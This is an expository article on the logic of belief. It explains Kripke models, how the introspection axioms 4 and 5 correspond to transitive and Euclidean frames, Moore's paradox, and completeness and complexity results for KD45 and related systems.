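# Introspective belief and its accessibility relation: transitivity, Euclideanness and why belief need not be reflexive

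## Possible worlds, belief and accessibility

Doxastic logic studies belief and epistemic logic studies knowledge, though many writers use "epistemic logic" for both. Each adds an operator to ordinary propositional logic. Bφ means "the agent believes φ" and Kφ means "the agent knows φ". Here φ can be any sentence, including one that already contains B or K, so the language can express beliefs about beliefs. With ¬ for "not", BBφ means that the agent believes that she believes φ, and B¬Bφ means that she believes that she does not believe φ. The problem of introspection is whether a believer must have such beliefs about herself. Logicians usually turn this into a question about the properties of a relation between possible worlds.

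Medieval logicians discussed principles of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), the modern subject begins with work that G. H. von Wright published in 1951. Jaakko Hintikka's *Knowledge and Belief* (1962) gave it a possible-worlds interpretation, and Caie's *Doxastic Logic* credits that book with starting the logic of belief. Hintikka himself worked with partial descriptions of worlds, which he called model sets. The models now in use are named after Saul Kripke. Blackburn, de Rijke and Venema, in *Modal Logic*, call the discovery, or rediscovery, of such models around 1960 the biggest single impetus to their field.

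### Models and the truth of a belief

A possible world is a way things might be, specified fully enough to make each sentence under study true or false. Someone who is unsure whether it is raining leaves open some worlds where it is and some where it is not. In a possible-worlds model of belief, she believes whatever is true at all the worlds she leaves open.

A Kripke model makes this exact with three ingredients. There is a non-empty set W of worlds. There is an accessibility relation R on W, which holds from world w to world v when v is compatible with everything the agent believes at w; in that case w accesses v, and R(w) is the set of all worlds that w accesses. Finally there is a valuation, which assigns to each atomic sentence (a sentence with no logical parts, such as "it is raining") the set of worlds where it is true. The connectives behave as in propositional logic: ¬φ is true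 at a world when φ is false there, and φ → ψ is false at a world only when φ is true and ψ false there. For belief the clause is this:

Bφ is true at w if and only if φ is true at every world in R(w).

R(w) depends on w because the agent's beliefs can differ from world to world. BBφ is true at w if and only if Bφ is true at every world v in R(w). This means φ must be true at every world in each such R(v), and so at every world two steps from w along the relation.

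In a model with two worlds, it is raining at w and dry at v. Let r be the sentence "it is raining". The agent is sure at w that it is dry, and she is just as sure at v, so R(w) = {v} and R(v) = {v}.

Suppose that w is the actual world. The only world in R(w) is v, and ¬r is true at v, so B¬r is true at w. That is, she believes that it is dry. She is wrong, since r is true at w. B¬r is also true at v, because v accesses only itself, so BB¬r is true at w, which means she correctly believes that she believes it is dry. She does not believe that it is raining, since r is false at v. The same holds at v, so at w she also correctly believes that she does not believe it is raining. Even in a model with only two worlds, an agent can therefore be wrong about the weather and right about her own beliefs.

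A world includes more than such outward facts. In *An Introduction to Logics of Knowledge and Belief*, van Ditmarsch, Halpern and colleagues (2015) describe a case in which Bob will be late for an interview with Alice and has left a message asking a friend to tell her. Bob cannot tell whether the message got through. A model of his situation needs two worlds that agree on who arrives on time and differ only in whether Alice knows that Bob will be late, which depends on where the arrows from each world lead.

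### Five axioms and three systems

Most discussion of idealised belief and knowledge concerns five principles. Each is a scheme in which φ and ψ stand for any sentences, and each has a version with the knowledge operator in place of B.

| Axiom | Formula | Plain reading | Condition on R |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | B(φ → ψ) → (Bφ → Bψ) | Whoever believes an implication and its first part believes its second part | none |
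| D | Bφ → ¬B¬φ | Nobody believes both a sentence and its negation | serial: every world accesses some world |
| T | Bφ → φ | What the agent believes is true | reflexive: every world accesses itself |
| 4 | Bφ → BBφ | Whoever believes something believes that she believes it | transitive: if w accesses v and v accesses u, then w accesses u |
| 5 | ¬Bφ → B¬Bφ | Whoever does not believe something believes that she does not believe it | Euclidean: if w accesses both v and u, then v accesses u |

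Axiom 4 is positive introspection and axiom 5 is negative introspection. T is plausible for knowledge, since nobody can know a falsehood, but the agent in the rain is a counterexample to it for belief.

The names of the standard logics are mostly lists of these axioms. All of them extend a minimal system, which has the truths of propositional logic, axiom K and two rules of inference: from φ and φ → ψ infer ψ, and from φ, once proved, infer Bφ. This minimal system is also called K, so the letter can stand for an axiom, a system or the knowledge operator. Adding D, 4 and 5 to the minimal system gives KD45, adding T and 4 gives S4, and adding T and 5 gives S5. Axiom 4 is a theorem of S5, but many authors list it anyway because of its philosophical interest.

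KD45 is the usual logic of idealised belief, and S5 is the most common choice for knowledge, at least in computer science and economics. Current work largely follows this convention. *Hypergraph Semantics for Doxastic Logics* (2025) says that writers on belief usually consider the schemes D, 4 and 5. *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) notes that authors often assume at least KD4, which omits negative introspection, but itself uses "believe" for models with any accessibility relation.

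### Truth in a model and validity on a frame

The last column of the table pairs axioms with shapes of relation. Understanding this pairing requires distinguishing truth at a world, validity in a model and validity on a frame. A formula is valid in a model when it is true at every world of the model. A frame consists of a model's worlds and the arrows between them, without the valuation, which specifies the worlds where each atomic sentence is true. A formula is valid on a frame when it is true at every world under every valuation.

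An axiom corresponds to a property of the accessibility relation through its validity on a frame, not its truth in a single model. If we keep the worlds and arrows of the rain example but make it rain at both w and v, the two worlds satisfy exactly the same formulas. They agree on r, the only atomic sentence, and so on every formula built from it with the connectives, and Bφ is true at either world exactly when φ is true at v. Every instance of T is therefore true throughout this model, because if Bφ is true at either world, φ is true at v and hence also at w. Yet w does not access itself, so the relation is not reflexive. The agent's beliefs at w are true by luck, because the one world she leaves open happens to match the actual one. If it is dry at v instead, as in the original example, T fails at w.

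The lecture slides in Sorbonne Université's *Modal Correspondence Theory* call this a "model accident" and recommend asking whether a formula holds because of the structure of R or because of a particular valuation. Quantifying over all valuations removes these accidents, so whether the formula holds depends only on R.

### The simplest match: consistency and seriality

Axiom D is valid on a frame if and only if the frame is serial. The proof has two halves, and the proofs for T, 4 and 5 follow the same plan.

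Every serial frame validates D, Bφ → ¬B¬φ. In a serial frame, each world w accesses some world v. If Bφ is true at w under any valuation, then φ is true at v, so ¬φ is false at v. This makes B¬φ false at w, so ¬B¬φ is true at w.

If D is valid on a frame, then every world in the frame accesses at least one world. The following proof follows the short one in PlanetMath's *modal logic D*. Let w be any world in the frame. Since D holds under every valuation, we can choose one that makes the atomic sentence p true at exactly the worlds in R(w). Then Bp is true at w, so by D, B¬p is false at w. But B¬p can be false at w only if ¬p is false at some world in R(w), so R(w) has at least one member.

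For D, the argument works with any valuation. If R(w) is empty, every sentence is vacuously true at all the worlds in R(w), so the agent at w believes both p and ¬p. For the other axioms, the argument depends on choosing a suitable valuation. One can also prove this half by contraposition, as the Sorbonne slides do, by starting from a frame that lacks the shape and building a valuation that makes the axiom false.

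The textbook *Logic 2* illustrates the empty case with a model of two worlds, where the first accesses the second and the second accesses nothing. Erasing the arrow from v to itself turns the rain model into one of this kind. At v, a world the agent merely considers possible, she now believes everything, including contradictions. At w, the actual world, her beliefs about the weather are unchanged, but since Br is now true at v, she believes that she believes it is raining, although she does not believe it is raining. Seriality excludes worlds that access nothing, so D is equivalent to the statement that the agent never believes a contradiction.

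A match of this kind concerns one axiom and one frame at a time, whereas the standard completeness theorems concern whole systems. As Caie sets out, a formula is derivable in KD45 exactly when it is true at every world of every model whose relation is serial, transitive and Euclidean. Anything we can prove from the axioms can therefore also be established by reasoning about the arrows between worlds, and vice versa.

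### Logical omniscience

Axiom K has no condition beside it in the table because it holds on every frame. If φ → ψ and φ are both true at every world in R(w), then so is ψ, whatever conditions R satisfies. More generally, if ψ follows logically from a set of sentences, then ψ is true at every world where they are all true, so an agent who believes them all also believes ψ. She also believes every logical truth, since those are true at all worlds.

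Logicians call this feature logical omniscience, and no real believer has it. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues point out that an agent who knows today's date and the rules of the calendar would, in these models, know the day of the week on which 26 July 5018 falls. Their cryptography example shows a more serious problem. Encryption is useful only because intruders cannot compute the prime factors of a large number in a reasonable time, even though those factors follow from arithmetic the intruders already accept.

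Hintikka recognized from the start, in 1962, that we can't infer that a person knows q just because q follows from something he knows, since he may not see that it follows. He first responded by changing the terminology, calling it "indefensible" rather than inconsistent for a person to deny a remote consequence of what he knows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics replied that calling the denial indefensible locates the fault in a proposition, when it lies in the person's limited abilities. Hintikka (1989) granted that the assumption of omniscience is "obviously mistaken" and that it seems a serious objection to the whole possible-worlds approach. By then he had proposed that the worlds an agent has not ruled out can include impossible worlds, in which a contradiction may hold unnoticed.

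Another response keeps the models and reads B more modestly, as what is implicit in the agent's beliefs, whether or not she has worked it out. Explicit belief then needs a separate account. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (2026) describes the whole problem as one of balance between the level of idealisation and the agents' logical abilities. That seems right, and it means that the introspection axioms place further requirements on an agent who has already finished all her deductions.

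### Three readings of the logic

How much the idealisation matters depends on how we interpret the logic. Caie distinguishes three readings. The logic could describe the belief states of actual agents, describe idealised belief states, or specify what an agent must believe to avoid being irrational.

If the models describe idealised states, Caie sees no substantive question about whether KD45 is the correct logic of belief. The choice of axioms is a choice of idealisation. We can study agents who are consistent and believe everything that follows from their beliefs but lack negative introspection, or agents who also have it, and either may be useful for some purpose.

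If the models describe actual agents, the question is substantive and the answers are disputed. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis both argued that possible-worlds models can represent belief because of its nature, but admitted that people in some sense contradict themselves and miss consequences of their beliefs. Lewis accounted for this by dividing a mind into fragments, each with its own model. A person could then believe φ in one fragment and φ → ψ in another without believing ψ in either.

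The normative reading resembles the Bayesian view of degrees of belief, on which the laws of probability determine which states of confidence are permissible, and reason requires whatever all the permissible states share. It differs from the idealised reading, as an example from Caie shows. An ideal agent would presumably believe that she is ideal, but an ordinary rational person is not required to believe this about herself, and would be foolish to. The beliefs an ideal agent has can therefore differ from those the rest of us ought to have, and someone may hold without contradiction that reason requires our beliefs to be consistent and closed under consequence but does not require us to be introspective.

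## Positive introspection and transitivity

Axiom 4, Bφ → BBφ, is valid on a frame exactly when the frame's relation is transitive. Blackburn, de Rijke and Venema remark in *Frames*, a chapter of their textbook, that our intuitions fade when modal operators are nested, as in BBφ, and they use the frame condition to help judge the axiom.

Transitivity means that whenever w accesses v, R(v) is a subset of R(w). An agent believes more when she leaves fewer worlds open, so on a transitive frame, in every world compatible with her beliefs, she believes at least everything she actually believes.

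The definition of accessibility does not guarantee transitivity. *Logic 2* has a parallel case about laws of nature. Suppose that the only law at one world is that ravens are black. A second world has no such law but happens to contain only black ravens. This doesn't break the first world's law, so the second world is physically possible relative to the first. A third world with white ravens is possible relative to the second but not relative to the first, so the relation is not transitive. Similarly, a world may fit everything an agent believes about ravens even though she has no opinion about them in that world. It is ruled out only if she also believes that she believes ravens are black, and axiom 4 supplies that further belief.

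### The two halves of the proof

Suppose that a frame is transitive and that Bφ is true at w under some valuation. Take any world v in R(w) and any world u in R(v). By transitivity, u is in R(w), so φ is true at u. Since φ is true at every u in R(v), Bφ is true at v. This holds for every v in R(w), so BBφ is true at w.

Suppose that a frame is not transitive. Then there are worlds w, v and u such that w accesses v and v accesses u, but w does not access u. Let p be true at exactly the worlds that w accesses. Then Bp is true at w. But p is false at u, so Bp is false at v and BBp is false at w. The axiom Bp → BBp therefore fails at w.

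Antonelli (2014), in *Classical Correspondence Theory for Basic Modal Logic*, gives a direct proof with the same valuation. If the axiom is valid, BBp must be true at w, so p must be true at u. Since p is true only at worlds that w accesses, w accesses u. The valuation works because it makes p true at as few worlds as Bp allows. If p were true anywhere else, it might be true at u, and then there would be no counterexample. The proof is the same with K in place of B, so the disputed principle that whoever knows something knows that she knows it also corresponds to transitivity.

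Three worlds are enough for a counterexample to positive introspection. World w accesses only v, v accesses only u, and u accesses only itself, so the relation is serial. The proposition p is true at exactly the worlds in R(w) = {v}.

| World | Accesses | p | Bp | BBp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | v | false | true | false |
| v | u | true | false | false |
| u | u | false | false | false |

Let p be "my brother is honest". At w the agent believes p. At v, the only world compatible with her beliefs at w, she believes that her brother is dishonest. So at w she believes that she believes he is dishonest. Perhaps a therapist has wrongly persuaded her that deep down she distrusts him.

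There are two easy ways to make the relation transitive. We can add an arrow from w to u, and then she no longer believes that her brother is honest. Or we can redirect v's arrow to v itself, and then she believes that she believes it. Transitivity rules out believing something without believing that one believes it, but it does not determine whether her belief about her brother or her belief about that belief has to change.

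### Axiom 4 in a non-transitive model

Like T in the rain example, axiom 4 can hold throughout a model whose relation lacks the matching property. Suppose the chain keeps its arrows, but p, the only atomic sentence, is true at both v and u. Since v and u each access only u, they then satisfy the same formulas. If Bφ is true at w, then φ is true at v and therefore at u, so BBφ is true at w. At v and at u, one step and two steps both lead only to u, so Bφ and BBφ have the same truth value there. Axiom 4 therefore holds at every world, even though w does not access u.

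A model with two worlds can satisfy positive introspection, Bφ → BBφ, without having a transitive accessibility relation. If worlds w and v access only each other and agree on the atomic sentences, then φ, Bφ and BBφ have the same truth value at both worlds, so Bφ → BBφ holds. The relation is not transitive, because w accesses v and v accesses w, but w does not access itself.

We can infer even less about the relation from the truth of a single instance in a model. If we add to the chain a second atomic sentence q, true only at v, then Bp → BBp is still true at w but Bq → BBq is false. On a frame, p can stand for any set of worlds, so Bp → BBp is valid exactly when every instance of the scheme is.

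### Belief at every level

Axiom 4 holds for any sentence φ, so we can replace φ with Bφ to get BBφ → BBBφ. Combined with Bφ → BBφ, this gives Bφ → BBBφ. Each further application adds another B, so by induction whoever believes φ believes that she believes it, and so on to any finite depth. We can also derive this from transitivity. A sentence with n belief operators in front of φ is true at w when φ is true at every world n steps from w. On a transitive frame, every such world is also one step from w.

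The agent also believes that she is introspective in this way. The rule that lets us infer Bψ from a proved ψ applies to the axiom, so B(Bφ → BBφ) is a theorem.

In Caie's treatment, common belief satisfies axiom 4 even if no member's own beliefs do. A group commonly believes φ when every member believes φ, every member believes that every member believes φ, and so on without end. The relation for common belief therefore holds from w to every world reachable from w by a finite path along the members' accessibility relations. Joining two such paths gives another, so the relation is always transitive.

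For a group of one, common belief is belief at every level. In the original chain, paths from w reach both v and u, so the agent believes p but not at every level. If her relation is transitive, paths lead only to worlds already accessible in one step, so if she believes something, she believes it at every level.

### The converse and density

Axiom 4 rules out beliefs that the agent does not believe she has. Its converse, BBφ → Bφ, rules out her believing that she believes something when she does not. The converse corresponds to density, which says that whenever w accesses v, there is a world x such that w accesses x and x accesses v. In an ordering of moments in time, density means that a third moment lies between any two. In a belief model, x may be w or v itself, so the condition holds whenever w accesses a world v that accesses itself.

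To prove this, first suppose that the frame is dense, that BBφ is true at w, and that w accesses v. By density, w accesses some x that accesses v. Bφ is true at x, so φ is true at v. Since v was any world in R(w), Bφ is true at w. Now suppose that the frame is not dense, so that some w accesses some v but no world in R(w) accesses v. Let p be false at v and true everywhere else. Then Bp is false at w but true at every world in R(w), so BBp is true at w. *Frames* contains the same argument in terms of possibility.

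Neither transitivity nor density implies the other. Rieger (2015), in *Moore's Paradox, Introspection and Doxastic Logic*, gives the natural numbers, with each number accessing all the larger ones, as an example of a transitive relation that is not dense. No natural number lies between 0 and 1. If p is false at 1 and true from 2 onwards, BBp is true at 0 and Bp is false there. (Rieger's text swaps these two truth values.) Adding an arrow from v to itself in the three-world chain gives a dense relation that is not transitive. Every arrow can now be split into two successive arrows, but w still does not access u, and the agent at w still believes p without believing that she believes it.

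For knowledge, the converse of positive introspection, KKφ → Kφ, is an instance of the truth axiom. Belief lacks that axiom, but KD45 still proves BBφ → Bφ. Axiom D gives ¬B¬Bφ from BBφ, and the contrapositive of axiom 5 then gives Bφ. Axioms D and 4 alone are not enough, since both hold on the natural numbers with < as the accessibility relation, but BBφ → Bφ can fail there.

Axiom 4 and its converse both belong to a family of principles stating that n nested belief operators imply m of them. Logicians have long asked whether adding such a principle to the minimal system K always yields a logic in which every non-theorem fails in some finite model. *Knocking Down Boxes* (2025) reports that the answer was known to be yes when n or m is 1, which covers both axioms, but that the general question stayed open for much longer.

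### Moore's sentence

G. E. Moore noticed that some sentences can be true and yet seem impossible to believe. Lechniak quotes Moore's example from a manuscript of about 1944: "I don't believe it's raining, but as a matter of fact it is". Its form is p ∧ ¬Bp, where ∧ means "and". This is true of anyone who hasn't noticed that it is raining, and other people can say so without any oddity, but a problem arises when that person believes it of herself.

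Suppose that a consistent, positively introspective agent does believe it.

1. B(p ∧ ¬Bp), by assumption.
2. Bp, from 1, since she believes the consequences of what she believes.
3. B¬Bp, from 1 in the same way.
4. BBp, from 2 by axiom 4.
5. ¬B¬Bp, from 4 by axiom D.

Lines 3 and 5 contradict, so no such agent believes Moore's sentence. In terms of arrows, seriality means that w accesses at least one world v, where p is true and Bp is false. So v accesses some world u where p is false. By transitivity, w also accesses u, but p must be true at every world in R(w).

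Without transitivity the argument fails at that last step, and the original three-world chain is a counterexample. At v, p is true and Bp is false. Since v is the only world in R(w), the agent at w believes p ∧ ¬Bp, which is Moore's sentence. She thinks that her brother is honest and that she does not believe he is. The relation is serial, so she has no contradictory beliefs. Rieger uses a model of this kind to show that consistency alone does not exclude Moorean belief.

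She also believes a stronger sentence, p ∧ B¬p ("he is honest, and I believe that he isn't"). Density is enough to exclude this sentence, because BB¬p then gives B¬p, which conflicts with Bp. It does not exclude Moore's original, p ∧ ¬Bp, because in the dense version of the chain, where v also accesses itself, that sentence is still true at v and the agent at w still believes it. According to Rieger, Jane Heal tried to solve Moore's paradox with a version of the converse axiom, and Green and Williams replied that this deals only with the stronger sentence.

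The corresponding result for knowledge, that nobody can know p ∧ ¬Kp, requires no introspection axiom. If someone knew p ∧ ¬Kp, she would know p, but by the truth axiom ¬Kp would be true, so she would not know p. Holliday and Icard, in *Moorean Phenomena in Epistemic Logic*, connect this with Fitch's paradox of knowability. If p is an unknown truth, then "p is true and unknown" is a truth that nobody can know. The argument from the truth axiom does not work for belief, because beliefs can be false.

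Hintikka thought that Moore's sentence supported a rule from which axiom 4 follows: if φ and Bφ together entail ψ, then Bφ entails Bψ. Substituting Bφ for ψ yields the axiom. Rieger objects that the example supports only the weaker principle B¬Bφ → ¬Bφ, which says that whoever believes that she does not believe φ is right about that. This principle contradicts lines 2 and 3 of the derivation directly, without axiom 4. Rieger proves that it is the weakest addition to K and D that excludes Moore's sentence, and that it also excludes every other sentence that is consistent but cannot be true if believed. On this view, Moorean belief is irrational because it guarantees a false belief, whereas a lack of introspection is more like bad eyesight than irrationality.

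Transitivity requires R(v) to be a subset of R(w) for every v in R(w), while the weaker axiom requires this for at least one such v. Suppose we add an arrow from w to itself in the original chain, and let p be true at w and v but not at u. The agent believes p at w but not at v, and both worlds are accessible from w, so at w she has no view about whether she believes p. Axiom 4 therefore fails at w, but she does not believe Moore's sentence there, and no valuation on this frame could make her believe it.

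She does, however, believe something very similar. BBp is false at both w and v, while p is true at both, so at w she believes "p, but I don't believe that I believe p". Rieger takes this example from Roy Sorensen and concedes that believing it seems irrational in much the same way as believing Moore's sentence. The argument from false belief doesn't rule this out, because the sentence can be true while she believes it, as it is here. Axiom 4 does, because applying it twice to Bp gives BBBp, which by D is incompatible with B¬BBp. Anyone who finds Sorensen's sentence as bad as Moore's therefore has a reason to want more than Rieger's axiom.

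## Negative introspection and Euclideanness

For each belief she has, an agent can believe that she has it and still be unsure which beliefs she lacks. Suppose a firm is about to fail and one of its employees is undecided about its future. Let p be "the firm will survive". At the actual world w, where p is false, she leaves open both w and a world v where p is true and she is sure of it, so R(w) = {w, v} and R(v) = {v}. She does not believe p at w, because she leaves w open and p is false there. But she also leaves v open, where she does believe p, so at w she does not believe that she lacks this belief.

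This relation is reflexive and transitive, so axioms D, T and 4 are all valid on the frame. Axiom 5, ¬Bφ → B¬Bφ, fails at w when φ is p. The failure is possible because w accesses both v and w, but v does not access w. Axiom 5 is valid on exactly the Euclidean frames, in which v accesses u whenever some world w accesses both v and u. The employee's relation violates this condition when u is w.

### The two halves of the proof

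Suppose that a frame is Euclidean and that Bφ is false at w under some valuation. Then w accesses some world u where φ is false. Let v be any world that w accesses. Since w accesses both v and u, v accesses u, so Bφ is false at v. This holds for every world v that w accesses, so B¬Bφ is true at w.

Suppose a frame is not Euclidean. Then some world w accesses both v and u, but v does not access u. Let p be false at u and true everywhere else. Bp is false at w, because w accesses u. But v accesses only worlds where p is true, so Bp is true at v. Since w accesses v, B¬Bp is false at w. The axiom ¬Bp → B¬Bp therefore fails at w.

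The valuation for axiom 4 made p true only at the worlds where Bp required it. This one makes p true at every world except u, so that Bp is false at w.

Battigalli and Bonanno (1999), in *Recent results on belief, knowledge and the epistemic foundations of game theory*, express Euclideanness as the condition that R(w) is a subset of R(v) for every v in R(w). Transitivity is the reverse inclusion. In every world compatible with her beliefs, an agent on a Euclidean frame therefore believes at most what she actually believes, whereas on a transitive frame she believes at least that.

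### Consequences of Euclideanness alone

The definition allows v and u to be the same world, so if w accesses v, then v accesses itself. This property, called secondary reflexivity, is relevant to whether an agent trusts her own beliefs. We can also swap v and u in the definition, so if w accesses both, each accesses the other. Unless R(w) is empty, it is therefore a cluster, a set of worlds that all access themselves and each other.

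A world can access the worlds in a cluster without any of them accessing it. In the rain example, w and v both access only v. The relation is Euclidean but not symmetric, because v does not access w.

A Euclidean relation need not be transitive either. Let w access only v, and let v and u each access both v and u. The only accessible worlds are v and u, so the relation is Euclidean. It is not transitive, because w accesses v and v accesses u, but w does not access u. If p is true only at v, the agent at w believes p and also believes that she does not believe it. She therefore believes Moore's sentence, "p, but I don't believe p", even though her beliefs are consistent and she has negative introspection. Axiom 5 allows this because it applies only to beliefs she lacks, and she does believe p.

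Euclideanness guarantees density, because every accessible world accesses itself. The converse of positive introspection, BBφ → Bφ, is therefore valid on every Euclidean frame, serial or not. The derivation in KD45 used axiom D, but axiom 5 is enough.

### The same beliefs in every accessible world

A relation R satisfies both introspection conditions, transitivity and Euclideanness, if and only if R(v) = R(w) for every world w and every v in R(w).

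To prove this, let v be any world in R(w). Transitivity makes R(v) a subset of R(w), and Euclideanness makes R(w) a subset of R(v), so the two sets are equal. Conversely, if R(v) equals R(w) whenever w accesses v, both inclusions hold, so the relation is transitive and Euclidean.

In words, the agent has exactly her actual beliefs in every world she considers possible, so she can be unsure about the weather or about what other people think, but not about what she believes. The employee's model breaks this rule because she is undecided at w and confident at v. If we add an arrow from v to w, she is undecided at both worlds and believes that she is. If we instead remove the arrow from w to itself, she is confident at both, and at w she is mistaken about the firm but right about her own confidence.

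Game theorists use the equation to model players who reason about each other. Bonanno (2012), in *Epistemic foundations of game theory*, gives each player a KD45 relation and specifies each player's strategy at every world. He also requires a player's strategy to be the same at every world in R(w) as at w, so players are certain of their own choices, though perhaps not of anyone else's. In his weak sense of "rational", a player chooses rationally at w if no other strategy would give her a higher payoff at every world in R(w). Whether she is rational at w therefore depends only on her strategy at w and on R(w). Both are the same at every world she considers possible, so she chooses rationally if and only if she believes she does.

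### The shape of the frames

The worlds of a Euclidean frame fall into clusters, though some worlds may lie outside any cluster. In *Completing the Picture*, Bednarczyk, Kieroński and Witkowski (2018) use "lantern" for a world that no world accesses. They prove that the non-lantern worlds of a connected Euclidean frame form a single cluster. A frame is connected if we can get from any world to any other by following arrows forwards or backwards.

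Suppose that x is not a lantern, so some world accesses x. By Euclideanness, x accesses itself. If x accesses y, then x accesses x and y, so y accesses x. If y also accesses z, then y accesses x and z, so x accesses z. The relation is therefore reflexive, symmetric and transitive among worlds that are not lanterns, and it divides them into separate clusters. A lantern cannot connect two clusters, because any two worlds it accesses also access each other. A connected frame therefore has at most one cluster.

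In the three-world example above, w is a lantern that accesses only part of the cluster {v, u}. Transitivity rules this out because if a lantern accesses x, and x accesses the whole cluster, then the lantern does too. Each connected part of a KD45 frame is therefore a cluster, possibly with lanterns outside it that each access all of it. K45, which lacks axiom D, also allows isolated worlds that access nothing.

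Only worlds reachable from w by following arrows forwards affect what is true at w. On a Euclidean frame, all of them can be reached in at most two steps. Halpern and Rêgo, in *Characterizing the NP-PSPACE Gap in the Satisfiability Problem for Modal Logic*, use this to describe, for each system, the part of a model that is reachable from w.

| System | Worlds in R(w) | Worlds two steps from w but not in R(w) |
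|---|---|---|
| K5 | any number, or none | any number, but none if R(w) is empty |
| KD5 | at least one | any number, or none |
| K45 | any number, or none | none |
| KD45 | at least one | none |
| S5 | at least one, including w | none |

In K5 and KD5 the last column is also empty whenever w accesses itself, because w is then inside the cluster. KD45 differs from S5 in that the actual world may lie outside the cluster of worlds the agent considers possible.

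### How nested beliefs collapse

Since R(v) = R(w) for every v in R(w), Bφ has the same truth value at every accessible world as at w. For one agent in KD45, this makes nested belief operators redundant:

- BBφ is equivalent to Bφ.
- B¬Bφ is equivalent to ¬Bφ.

Of the four implications involved, only B¬Bφ → ¬Bφ needs consistency. The implication Bφ → BBφ is axiom 4, ¬Bφ → B¬Bφ is axiom 5, and BBφ → Bφ follows from density. Rieger proposed B¬Bφ → ¬Bφ as a weaker alternative to axiom 4. It fails if R(w) is empty, because the agent then believes everything, including φ and ¬Bφ. With axiom D, it follows from axiom 4 by the argument that ruled out belief in Moore's sentence.

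Other sentences combine a claim about the world with a claim about the agent's beliefs. van Ditmarsch and colleagues list equivalences that simplify such sentences for knowledge in S5, and their counterparts hold for belief in K45, even without axiom D. With ∨ for "or", they are:

- B(φ ∨ Bψ) is equivalent to Bφ ∨ Bψ.
- B(φ ∨ ¬Bψ) is equivalent to Bφ ∨ ¬Bψ.

To prove the first, suppose Bψ is true at w. Then it is true throughout R(w), so both sides are true. If Bψ is false at w, it is false throughout R(w), so φ ∨ Bψ has the same truth value as φ at each accessible world, and both sides reduce to Bφ. The proof of the second is similar. Believing a conjunction is equivalent to believing each of its parts, so we can apply these equivalences repeatedly to rewrite any sentence about one agent into one with no belief operator inside another.

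Let r be "it is raining" again, and suppose that the agent believes the conditional r → Br, "if it is raining, I believe that it is". This is equivalent to ¬r ∨ Br, so by the first equivalence she believes it if and only if B¬r ∨ Br is true. Surprisingly, this means that she can trust herself to notice rain only if she already has an opinion about whether it is raining. If she does not believe that it is raining, then by negative introspection she believes that she does not, and from this and the conditional she concludes that it is not raining.

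The collapse also limits how many different things we can say about one agent. If p is the only atomic sentence, the truth of any formula at w in a KD45 model depends only on whether p is true at w and whether p is true at all, some but not all, or none of the worlds in R(w). That gives 2 × 3 = 6 possible situations. Two formulas are equivalent if they are true in the same situations, so there are only 2⁶ = 64 formulas up to equivalence, however many operators they contain.

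### Completeness

K45 proves exactly the formulas that are true at every world of every transitive and Euclidean model, serial or not. This completeness theorem is like the one for KD45. Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems. Part I*, state both results for any number of agents and credit them to a 1992 paper by Halpern and Moses. One direction, soundness, follows from the correspondence proofs because the rules of inference preserve validity.

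Van Ditmarsch and colleagues sketch the usual proof of the other direction, which constructs a single model out of sentences. Its worlds are the maximal consistent sets, which are sets of sentences that are consistent in the system but become inconsistent if we add any other sentence. A set Γ accesses a set Δ when Δ contains φ for every sentence Bφ in Γ. An atomic sentence is true at exactly the sets that contain it, and one can then prove the same for all sentences. If the system does not prove φ, some maximal consistent set contains ¬φ, so φ is false at that world.

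We still have to show that the relation in this model is transitive and Euclidean and, for KD45, serial. Suppose that Γ accesses Δ. If Γ contains Bφ, then by axiom 4 it contains BBφ, so Δ contains Bφ. If Γ does not contain Bφ, it contains ¬Bφ, and by axiom 5 it contains B¬Bφ, so Δ contains ¬Bφ. Γ and Δ therefore contain the same sentences of the form Bφ. Since these sentences determine which sets a world accesses, R(Δ) = R(Γ), and the relation is transitive and Euclidean. In KD45, axiom D ensures that the sentences φ with Bφ in Γ are jointly consistent, so at least one maximal consistent set contains them all, and Γ accesses it.

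This model is infinite if there are infinitely many atomic sentences, but much simpler models are enough for a single agent. According to *Extensions of K5* (van der Giessen, Jalali and Kuznets, 2023), a formula is a theorem of KD45 exactly when it is true at w in every model that consists of a finite cluster and one world w outside it that accesses the whole cluster. This covers the case where the actual world is inside the cluster, because we can add a copy of that world outside the cluster that has the same true atomic sentences, accesses the same worlds and therefore satisfies the same formulas.

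### The complexity of satisfiability

A formula is satisfiable in a system if it is true at some world of some model of that system. How hard it is to decide whether a formula is satisfiable depends largely on axiom 5. In 1977 Richard Ladner proved that the problem is NP-complete for S5 but PSPACE-complete for K, T and S4. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in a time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. It is in PSPACE if a computer can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory, though this may take much longer. The complete problems are the hardest in their class, and computer scientists generally believe that PSPACE is larger than NP.

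Halpern and Rêgo show that negative introspection, axiom 5, accounts for the gap between NP-completeness and PSPACE-completeness. When we add any selection of the axioms D, T, 4 and 5 to the minimal system K, satisfiability for one agent is NP-complete if the selection includes 5 and PSPACE-complete if it does not.

The reason is that axiom 5 allows small models. Suppose a formula is true at world w of a KD45 model. For each part of the formula of the form Bψ that is false at w, we keep one world in R(w) where ψ is false. We also keep w, plus one world in R(w) if we have not kept any yet, and discard the rest. Because R(v) = R(w) for every v in R(w), a world that makes Bψ false at w also makes it false at every accessible world, so each part of the formula keeps its truth value at the worlds we keep. The number of remaining worlds grows no faster than the length of the formula. A computer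 can therefore guess a model of this size and quickly check whether the formula is true in it.

For Euclidean frames that are not transitive, Halpern and Rêgo keep a second group of worlds, two steps from w. Without axiom 5, each world we keep may need further worlds to make belief formulas false there, those may need others, and so on through every level of nesting. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues give a bound of 2ⁿ worlds for K, T and S4, where n is the length of the formula.

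The difference remains when the language has very few atomic sentences. *Complexity of finite-variable fragments of propositional modal logics of symmetric frames* (2019) reports that in every extension of K5, finitely many atomic sentences yield only finitely many non-equivalent formulas, so deciding satisfiability takes polynomial time. The logics of transitive frames, with or without reflexivity, remain PSPACE-hard even with a single atomic sentence.

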